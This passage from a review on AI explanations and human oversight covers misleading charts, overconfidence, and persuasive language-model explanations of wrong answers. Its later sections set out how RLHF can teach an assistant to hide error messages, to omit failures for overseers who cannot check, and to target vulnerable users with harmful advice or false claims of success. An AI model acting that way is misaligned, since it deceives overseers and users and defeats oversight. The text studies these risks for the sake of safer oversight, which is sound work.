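The chart doesn't show whether increasing both BMI and insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the researchers removed any minus signs from the weights before scaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a simpler model has only three weights, 1.2 for glucose, 0.7 for BMI and −0.1 for insulin. The bars would be 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. They would be the same if the weight for insulin were +0.1, although more insulin would then raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it. With the negative weight, the effect of increasing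 both depends on the amounts. Adding one unit each of BMI and insulin raises the model's total by 0.6, but adding one unit of BMI and ten of insulin lowers it by 0.3.

Only about one participant in five recognised that a feature-importance chart doesn't show whether such a statement is true, and those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly (p < .001). Some who answered wrongly may have relied on general knowledge, since many people know that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. That would still be a problem in oversight, because an overseer who assumes that the model treats insulin the way a doctor would won't notice when it doesn't.

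The decision surface led to a different mistake. The open statement was that BMI and glucose, the two measurements on the map, had influenced the patient's result more than any others. Readers tended to assume they were shown because they mattered most, but software had picked them at random from the measurements the model used. A simplified explanation that gives an overseer two of seven reasons could easily create the same impression.

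### Are easy explanations more misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that highly comprehensible explanations are more open to misinterpretation. Participants found the decision surface and the importance chart easiest to understand, and they were worse at recognising the limits of these two than those of counterfactuals. The model architecture doesn't fit this pattern, because participants found it by far the hardest to understand but did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations. The claim therefore depends largely on counterfactuals, one of the four kinds of explanation, and each kind was tested with its own statements.

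The scoring may also have made counterfactuals look harder than they were. It treated as settled one statement that a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result. This follows only if the reader assumes that the counterfactual is the smallest change that would have worked. A careful reader who didn't assume this and answered "cannot infer" would have lost a point.

Individuals who understood more of what the explanations stated were neither significantly better nor worse at recognising what the explanations left open (p = .10). Understanding an explanation doesn't seem to cause or prevent misreading it, so an overseer could get a perfect score on a quiz about its contents and still have drawn several false conclusions from it.

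Participants were least likely to agree that counterfactuals were detailed enough. Perhaps readers are more careful with a single sentence because it is obviously incomplete, whereas a chart with a bar for every measurement seems to cover everything. If so, a tailored explanation that looks complete may be riskier than one that is visibly short.

Better-educated participants recognised slightly more of the open questions. Each step up a five-level education scale went with 0.17 more correct answers out of four, or about 0.7 between the lowest and highest levels. The readers most likely to receive simplified explanations may therefore be somewhat more prone to read too much into them. Neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning significantly predicted this skill, so it isn't safe to assume that a technically trained overseer would notice what was missing.

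### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had found similar overconfidence long before anyone studied AI explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding lower than they had at first. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

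People may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. An overseer who operates an AI system every day could make this mistake about it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that an overseer may never open technical details kept one click away because she feels she already knows them.

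In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in people given AI explanations, before language models made prose explanations easy to produce. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions, then ran the study with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the risk of default. Shading based on Shapley values showed how much each table entry raised or lowered the prediction. Shapley values take the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction and divide it among the applicant's characteristics. Participants rated how well they understood the AI before and after a test of their understanding. As in the earlier experiments, their ratings fell after the test.

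An example shows how such explanations can mislead someone who tries to infer the whole model from single cases. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment and half, independently, are self-employed. The AI predicts a 50% risk of default for people with both characteristics and 10% for everyone else, so the average is 20%. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values must add up to 30 percentage points, the difference between 50% and the average. If the calculation adds the missed payment first, the expected risk rises from 20% to 30%. If it adds the missed payment second, the risk rises from 30% to 50%. The Shapley value for the missed payment is the average of those two increases, 15 points, and self-employment also gets 15 by the same reasoning.

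The lender sees "+15" beside each characteristic and will probably conclude that the risk would be 35% if the applicant hadn't missed a payment. It would actually be 10%. Both numbers on the screen are correct, but they don't show that the AI reacts only to the combination of the two characteristics.

The fall in ratings among Chromik and colleagues' participants shows that ratings taken straight after an explanation are unstable. A system that adapts to an overseer's perceived understanding should therefore at least have her explain or predict something before she rates that understanding. The fall doesn't measure how much the participants had understood, because a hard test can lower the confidence of someone who understands a system fairly well.

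### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation simplified to the extreme contains no information. Researchers call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared them with real ones by asking 189 Americans to choose the best age for fictional people to claim their state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third received no explanation. Another third received placebic ones, for instance that filing at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received actionable ones, for instance that this person will live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments.

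All three groups then decided ten new cases without help. Their choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The actionable group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group (p = .0025), but not significantly more accurate than the group given no explanations (p = .073). It did earn significantly larger bonuses than the no-explanation group (p = .036), based on how close each choice was to the best age.

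Satisfaction with the AI assistant was equivalent in the placebic and actionable groups, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). But two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoyment, so it doesn't measure perceived understanding. The actionable group gave somewhat higher ratings when asked how much the explanations had helped them understand the cases, but the difference was not significant (p = .091), and the ratings were not close enough to count as equal either. People who gave higher ratings also tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), so the ratings contain some information, but not enough to judge an individual by.

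### Prose that makes charts feel clearer

Language models can now explain almost any chart in plain words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts about AI predictions, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On five-point scales, the explanation raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were larger for people who rarely used explainable-AI tools.

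Nobody tested whether the novices had understood the charts, so their larger gains are not clear evidence for giving novices more explanation. Truss and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained more because they had more to learn, or because fluent text gave them an illusion of understanding. The measure of experience is also doubtful, because 59% of participants said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for an online sample, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

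Other details suggest caution about the gains. Participants spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included the text, which was not a significant difference, so they either skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart. The researchers had also told the model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart that marked a suspected fault on a circuit board, the text therefore reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading this could increase trust without helping anyone understand the chart, and perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other.

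The same text also included a useful warning that the colours show where the AI found something unusual, but not why, or what kind of defect it is. A test like Xuan and colleagues' could show whether readers took notice of the warning.

### Tests that expose a gap

Asking an overseer to predict what the system will do in new cases can reveal what she has missed. The lender in the loan example would predict a risk of 35% for an applicant with no missed payments, and her mistake would be obvious. But randomly chosen cases may not reveal such a mistake. If an omitted fact matters in 2% of cases, a test of ten random cases has only about an 18% chance of including one of them. The tester should instead choose cases where the full and simplified explanations would lead to different predictions, which requires a record of what the system left out.

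Prediction tests reveal false beliefs only about the cases they include. Asking readers what they can't infer from an explanation can reveal other false beliefs, such as the belief that the two measurements it displays must be the most important. The test should mix statements that readers can judge from the explanation with statements they can't, as Xuan and colleagues did, because otherwise someone could get full marks by answering "cannot infer" every time.

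Comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether the overseer is likely to go looking for what she is missing. In Xuan and colleagues' study, treating the confidence ratings as percentages gives these averages:

| Type of statement | Confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the explanation | 72 | 64% | 8 points |
| Left open by the explanation | 67 | about 28% | about 39 points |

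People were slightly less sure about the open statements, but their confidence should have fallen much further. An overseer with a gap of 39 points would rarely feel the doubt that might well lead one with a gap of 8 points to check the full report.

None of these tests measures whether she catches the AI's errors. To measure that, an employer would also need to include known errors in her work and count how many she accepts. A later section covers people accepting wrong answers from language models.

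### Would complete explanations be safer?

Defenders of simplification can reply that a complete explanation overloads working memory and that many people won't read it. The evidence supports both points. In Xuan and colleagues' architecture condition, participants could see the whole model but judged only half of the settled statements correctly and still missed most of the open ones. Novices in Li and colleagues' study also struggled with longer answers under time pressure, and some students in Bahel and colleagues' study read only the first page.

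A complete explanation may not be possible. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a full one would have to cover every cause and condition. In practice, explanations of large AI systems are incomplete for the same reason. More realistically, a simplified explanation should include every fact that would change the overseer's decision and should not invite false conclusions about the rest.

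No experiment described here shows that simplifying an explanation for novices makes them miss more AI errors. Xuan and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, not long and short versions of the same one, and their participants had no AI mistakes to catch. Their results still justify testing a simplified explanation before overseers depend on it, rather than treating good ratings as proof that it works.

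Xuan and colleagues also discuss two remedies, neither of which they tested. The first is to tell readers what an explanation leaves out. They doubt that this would be enough, because nobody could list every omission and readers might not apply the warnings. They prefer the second, which is to combine explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, an importance chart could be shown beside a counterfactual so that readers don't have to guess which measurements matter most.

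That pair would not have been enough to judge the statement that participants got wrong. The statement was about what had influenced one patient's result, while the chart shows what matters to the model overall. In a logistic regression, a feature's influence on a patient's result also depends on her own measurements, so an unusually high insulin level could matter a lot to her result even if insulin has a short bar in the chart. Adding the chart might therefore lead participants to a different false conclusion.

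A short warning about the mistake readers are most likely to make seems more practical than a list of every limitation. Designers could find that mistake by showing a few readers statements that the explanation doesn't settle and seeing which ones they confidently judge true or false. Under the diabetes chart, one line would be enough: "A long bar means a strong effect, but the effect can be in either direction."

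## Language-model explanations of wrong answers

Language models can write fluent arguments for wrong answers about almost anything, for any level of reader. A note under a chart can prevent a common misreading, but it won't protect an overseer from such an argument. Two research projects from 2026 tested whether people who read these arguments can still tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

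### Problems that most people couldn't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged whether eight AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had studied these subjects at school but usually couldn't solve the problems, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed fee.

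The first group saw only the answer, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. For the fourth group, another model wrote an argument that the answer was correct. For the fifth, it wrote one argument for the answer and one against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
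|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The third column is the over-reliance rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it falls as the AI improves. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust in the answer-only group would have been about 9% instead of 47%, but people would still have accepted 54% of the AI's errors.

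Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell the difference. They also say in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their figures don't support this, because false trust was highest with the answer alone. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. On d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, the results were about 0.57 with the trace, 0.54 with the arguments for and against, and 0.16 with the answer alone. Only the one-sided argument raised over-reliance, by about four percentage points.

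All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point fall in over-reliance with arguments for and against has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### People who knew the solution and people who didn't

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

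| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Argument for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

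People who knew the solution were most accurate when they saw only the answer, though the summary was less than a point behind and led to lower false trust. People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly worse than a coin toss with only the answer, and better with every kind of explanation. This looks like the expertise reversal effect, in which help for novices hinders experts, but here people were spotting errors rather than learning.

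The evidence for the experts' half of the pattern is very limited. Among people who knew the solution, the published percentages fit 28 correct judgements out of 35 for those who saw only the answer and 8 out of 13 for those who saw arguments for and against. With so few judgements, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about ±30 points. The trace made people who couldn't solve the problem 12 points more accurate, with a margin of about ±16. The largest benefit of any explanation was for people who might have solved the problem with more time, who were 17 points more accurate with arguments for and against than with the answer alone. That benefit has a margin of about ±14, but it is the best result from twelve comparisons.

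If the pattern is real, a system should adapt to how well the overseer knows the particular case and not only to her general expertise. The same participant could know how to solve one chemistry problem but not the next. Asking her whether she knows the solution takes a few seconds, and she can't mislead the system by borrowing technical words, as the novices in Li and colleagues' study might have done. But her answer still reflects her confidence as well as her knowledge. People who said they knew the solution and saw only the AI's answer misjudged one in five answers, and the figures suggest that all of these mistakes came from accepting wrong answers.

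Tailoring would probably improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose people know the solution to 10% of problems, might solve 45% and can't solve the other 45%, which is roughly the mix in this experiment. Showing each person the explanation that worked best at their level of familiarity would give an accuracy of about 63%, compared with about 61% for showing everyone the trace or showing everyone the arguments for and against. Even this gain is probably an overestimate, because the best explanation for each level was chosen after seeing the results.

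For people who couldn't solve the problem, no explanation raised accuracy above 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. An employer would do better to pass these problems to someone who can solve them than to look for a better explanation.

### Law questions and visual puzzles

In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students did much better with explanations. They answered four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and all of them saw an AI's chosen answer. One group of about 20 saw nothing more, while the others also saw explanations by ChatGPT, explanations based on a commercial study guide, or the AI's stated confidence in each option.

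Students who saw ChatGPT's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's choice (p < .001). The AI was right 60% of the time, and only the group with ChatGPT's explanations did better. Even if these students accepted every right answer from the AI, they must have found the correct option in at least 31% of the cases where it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call this error recovery. The recovery rate was still below half, so the students also got most of those questions wrong. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, possibly by mistake, so the accuracy result is more reliable.

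The other task used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people choose one of eight figures to complete a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles and wrong on four. Students who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities for the eight options recovered from 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, that is about 13 of 80 errors compared with 30 of 80. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

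How the researchers chose the puzzles matters more than the difference between .055 and the usual threshold of .05. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network that scores the eight options. For each group, the researchers selected ten puzzles so that the group's AI got the required number right and wrong, so the groups could have seen different puzzles and different kinds of mistake. If DCNet's errors were easier to spot, its users would have recovered from more of them even without seeing any probabilities.

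### What changed between April and August

The April version was called *The Persuasion Paradox*. It stated without qualification that explanations led to lower accuracy and worse error recovery than probabilities did on the puzzles, and it warned of "the mere illusion of understanding". Part of its evidence came from an experiment in which people saw the AI's help in stages. In that experiment, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

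The August revision dropped the paradox from the title and describes the advantage of probabilities as "descriptive", meaning it appeared in the averages but wasn't statistically significant. It also states that no added support on the puzzles was significantly better than the AI's choice alone. It mainly concludes that designers should match the form of help to the task and to the evidence people have.

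The revision is also more careful about a policy that Cohen and colleagues call selective automation. The policy used the AI's answer when DCNet's top option was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. The April version presented this as the most accurate approach on the puzzles. The revision explains that nobody worked under the policy, and that the researchers calculated its score from the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities. The policy is still reasonable where probabilities track accuracy, as DCNet's did. On the law questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the policy would rarely have used a person's answer.

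The result for the law questions still held after the revision, so it is hard to defend a general claim that explanations only persuade people. But the two tasks also differed in the AI, the number of options and probably the quality of the explanations, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Why being able to check matters

An explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers tend to come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones. Suppose a reader finds the explanation convincing for a share c of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. After she reads a convincing explanation,

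odds that the answer is right = previous odds × (c ÷ w).

If she can check the steps, she will find flaws in many explanations of wrong answers, so w will be lower than c. If she can't, she can judge only whether the text is fluent and sounds expert. A language model can produce such text whether its answer is right or wrong, so c and w will be nearly equal. The explanation should then leave her belief almost unchanged, but it may well make her more confident.

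The results from Palod and colleagues are close to a direct test of this. After each judgement, the researchers asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One can calculate from the published figures how often the AI was right when participants said yes.

| Explanations rated helpful | AI actually right | People accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
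| Reasoning trace | about 55% | 86.7% |
| Summary of the trace | about 52% | 77.3% |
| Argument for | about 51% | 69.3% |
| Arguments for and against | about 53% | 59.7% |

The AI was right half the time, so a helpful-seeming trace should have raised readers' confidence that an answer was right from 50% to about 55%, but they accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful. They accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, and only 22% when they didn't. The ratings don't prove that the traces persuaded them, because readers who already believed an answer may have rated its trace more generously. Either way, there is little reason to expect better judgement from readers if a system adjusts its explanations to raise these ratings.

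The law questions were easier to check than those in the exam experiment, where a participant might have needed a fact about chemistry that wasn't on the screen. An LSAT question contains the argument to be assessed, so a student can compare each sentence of the explanation with it. Cohen and colleagues had also prompted ChatGPT to explain how every option related to the question, not just the one it chose, so a student could notice if the reason for another option was better.

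To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences about shapes and rows back into a picture and compare it with the puzzle on the page. The April version suggests that this uses up visual working memory. That could explain why explanations produced poor results on the puzzles, and it would give employers a reason to match explanations to the task before matching them to a person's memory score. But the experiments compared tasks, so the working-memory account remains a hypothesis.

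Readers may also fail to check what they could. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed reasoning chains and found that trust mostly tracked whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Leaving out steps had little effect on trust, apparently because readers assumed the missing steps were too obvious to mention. Shortening an explanation for an expert might therefore remove the faulty step without making her more suspicious. Some participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) overlooked explanations altogether when they felt they already understood the topic.

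### Giving people the source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents with the full text, passages found by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full text, at comparable quality. The explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

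*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows the limits of this approach. When physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, they adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted their own wrong answer, and resisted 92% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer. When they judged that a source did support it, they adopted 77% of such correct advice but resisted only 35% of such wrong advice. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may simply have been more plausible. But the results suggest that even an expert can check a source, think it agrees with the AI, and give up a correct answer.

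### Showing the case against an answer

An argument against an answer gives an overseer something to look for. That may be why people who saw arguments both for and against an answer had the lowest over-reliance rate in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though the difference could be due to chance.

Showing both arguments compares less favourably with showing the reasoning trace. People who saw both arguments caught about seven more of every 100 wrong answers than those who saw the trace, but they also rejected about seven more of every 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, showing both arguments would be better than showing the trace only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

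At least one of the objections was also weak. For a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, the case against its answer warned that someone might mishandle a substitution or forget to halve the result, but the AI had done neither. A model that must always supply objections will invent some for right answers, and an overseer who sees such warnings every time may learn to skip them. An objection to a specific faulty step would be easier to check, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't separate the effect of the objections from that of the extra text, since people who saw both arguments could have had up to twice as much to read as those who saw one.

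### Combining several kinds of explanation

Xuan and colleagues' proposal to combine explanations that fill each other's gaps could also apply to language models. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) examines highlighted words, prose explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that each gives a different view of the model and none is sufficient for every task. Highlights show which parts of the input mattered but not how they fit together. Prose connects them but may be persuasive without matching the model's computation. Showing both would at least let a reader check whether the prose relies on words that aren't highlighted.

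Sun has combined them more closely. In one fact-checking method, software first finds passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict and that affect how certain the model is. The model must then explain its uncertainty by referring to those passages. Human raters generally found these explanations less redundant and more helpful, but such ratings are weak evidence of whether readers catch more errors.

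*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), also part of the thesis, reports a larger user study with 208 online participants. Each participant judged eight claims using an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents they could open, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Each group also saw either an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no real explanation. In every condition, participants named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the evidence less when they had a prose explanation, and people who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations.

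This supports making evidence easy to reach, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the study doesn't test whether combining several works better. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened a linked source only 22–28% of the time. But in their own pilot sessions, people with no time limit often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its verdict. An overseer with 15 seconds per case will probably act more like the people who didn't open the source.

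Several explanations from the same model aren't independent evidence. If the model has misread a scan, its highlights, prose and reasoning trace could all reflect the same misreading, and their agreement would make the error look better supported. A second person who had read the scan without seeing the AI's answer would provide a more independent check. Where that is too expensive, the overseer could record her own answer before seeing the AI's, as participants who said they knew the solution did in the exam experiment. She would then know to look closely wherever the two answers disagreed, whichever explanation she went on to read.

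## Explanations trained on the overseer's approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their output, and they could also train a model on an overseer's ratings of its explanations. The model would then learn which explanations she approves of. In the driving simulator, choosing explanations by people's stated preferences led them to accept more bad advice, even though the adviser could only choose among explanations the researchers had written. A model that writes its own explanations can also learn to leave out information that would make her less likely to approve.

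### How a rater's blind spot enters the training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two samples of a model's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm builds a scoring rule that predicts these choices, then adjusts the model to score highly. The standard version assumes that the rater saw everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when the rater sees only part of it.

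In their model, each run of the AI has a true value to the rater, but she sees only part of it, such as a log file. She considers which runs could have produced that log, judges how likely each one is, and averages their values. This average is the run's apparent value. When she compares two runs, she picks the first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (apparent value of first − apparent value of second))),

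where a larger β means that she chooses more consistently. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns the apparent values and favours whatever behaviour looks best on average.

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Averaged over many runs,

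apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

Suppose training selects behaviour A because it looks better than behaviour B, although B is worth more. Apparent value minus true value must then be larger for A than for B. By the equation, A must have more overestimation error than B, less underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a behaviour looks better than the alternative and causes more overestimation, and overjustification when a behaviour is worth less than the alternative but causes less underestimation. An AI that overjustifies puts effort into making a good impression when it should have put that effort into the work.

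### The hidden error message

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the graphics card. Installing the driver earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can discard error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, but this subtracts a further r points because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

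If the assistant hides a failure, the log looks the same as if it had stopped after the driver, so the rater has to guess which happened. Suppose that r is 1, that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that she thinks a missing message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A hidden failure is truly worth −5 and stopping after the driver is worth 1, so she rates the log at their average, −2. She rates an openly logged failure at its true value, −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her rating by 2 points while lowering the true value by 1 point.

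| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last row, an example of deceptive inflation with an overestimation error of 1.5. If h is the rater's suspicion that a missing message means a hidden failure, hiding looks better than honest logging whenever

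1 − h × (5 + r) > −4, or equivalently h < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

With r at 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure for honest logging to be the better strategy. If she disliked hidden failures much more, with r at 20, a suspicion above 20% would be enough.

Greater suspicion can cause another problem, overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that the overseer is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, because attempting CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But stopping produces a silent log, which she values at −4.4. RLHF therefore favours attempting CUDA with full logging, which will probably fail but proves that the assistant hid nothing. In a second example, a rater doubts that silence means success, so the assistant learns to produce long success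 messages she would rather not read. An explanation could become too long for an overseer in the same way.

Nobody in these examples wants the rater to be misled. The result assumes a single rater with fixed values, unlimited comparisons, and a log that depends only on what happened. It also assumes that the rater averages correctly over her beliefs, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic, and that she doesn't know how the assistant generally behaves. If she knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent value would equal the true one. In small simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion the formula predicts. These simulations confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how often real training has this effect.

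### Correcting for what the rater believed

Lang and colleagues propose telling the algorithm what the rater believed when she saw each log. It could then treat her rating of −2 as an average over two possibilities instead of the value of what actually happened. In four small simulations where standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, the corrected version found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

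The failure occurred in the hidden error message example, using the numbers in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. The ratings therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, so an algorithm could wrongly assign an extremely high value to success with errors discarded. More ratings wouldn't help, because every rating of that log would have the same ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values.

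This correction needs a model of each rater's beliefs, which Lang and colleagues note "can differ from human to human". A radiologist and a trainee would draw different conclusions from a report that doesn't mention slice thickness. A system that modeled this difference could correct their ratings, but a system trained to earn high ratings could use the same model to choose what to leave out without each of them noticing. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial information with expensive ones based on the full record, which requires no model of anyone's beliefs.

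### Why it matters who can check

Suppose many overseers rate an AI's reports from 0 to 10, and half of them can check a report against the underlying data. A full report gets an 8 from everyone, because overseers rate even a good report lower when it lists failures. A report that omits the failures gets a 10 from overseers who can't check it and a 5 from those who can.

| What the AI reports | Can't check | Can check | Average |
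|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, to everyone | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| No failures, to anyone | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| No failures, only to those who can't check | 10 | 8 | 9.0 |

If the AI knows nothing about individual overseers, training on these ratings favours honesty, because honest explanations average 8 and explanations that omit failures average 7.5. Once the AI can tell which overseers are able to check its explanations, it gets the highest approval by omitting failures only for those who can't. Average approval then rises from 8 to 9, but the half of overseers who can't check no longer get the facts they most need.

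An AI that knows which overseers can check can also gain by omitting failures even when few overseers can't check. If s is the share who can't, omitting failures for everyone earns 10s + 5(1 − s), which exceeds 8, the amount earned by always reporting them, only if s is above 60%. Omitting failures only for overseers who can't check earns 8 + 2s, which exceeds 8 for any s above zero.

The AI also wouldn't need to be certain whether a particular overseer can check. Omission would score higher than honesty on average if the chance that she can't is above 60%. If the AI classified both groups with the 67% accuracy that Conati and colleagues achieved for need for cognition, selective omission would score about 8.2 on average, still slightly more than honesty. The scores are invented, and different ones would change these thresholds or make omission score higher than honesty even without targeting.

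An employer who asked her best experts to review the reports they get from the AI would find nothing wrong, because the AI gives experts full reports. Reviewers would have to look at the reports sent to overseers who can't check them. If they reviewed a random share k of these and replaced the rating with 0 whenever they found an omission, omitting failures would earn 10(1 − k) on average. Honest reports would earn more once k was above 20%, provided that the reviewers never missed an omission and the AI couldn't predict which reports they would read.

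### Early evidence from 2024

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce a selective strategy of this kind. They trained small language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, most of these users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded harmful agreement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details about their background. It gave them harmful advice and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

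In another setting, similar to the hidden error message, users asked an assistant to book something but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, often found no change after the training. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed the minority to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that selective harm is possible but not how common it is. They also point out that models usually get no information about the paid raters who judge them, and so can learn only strategies that work on raters in general. In the reporting example, honesty is the best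 strategy when the model has no such information.

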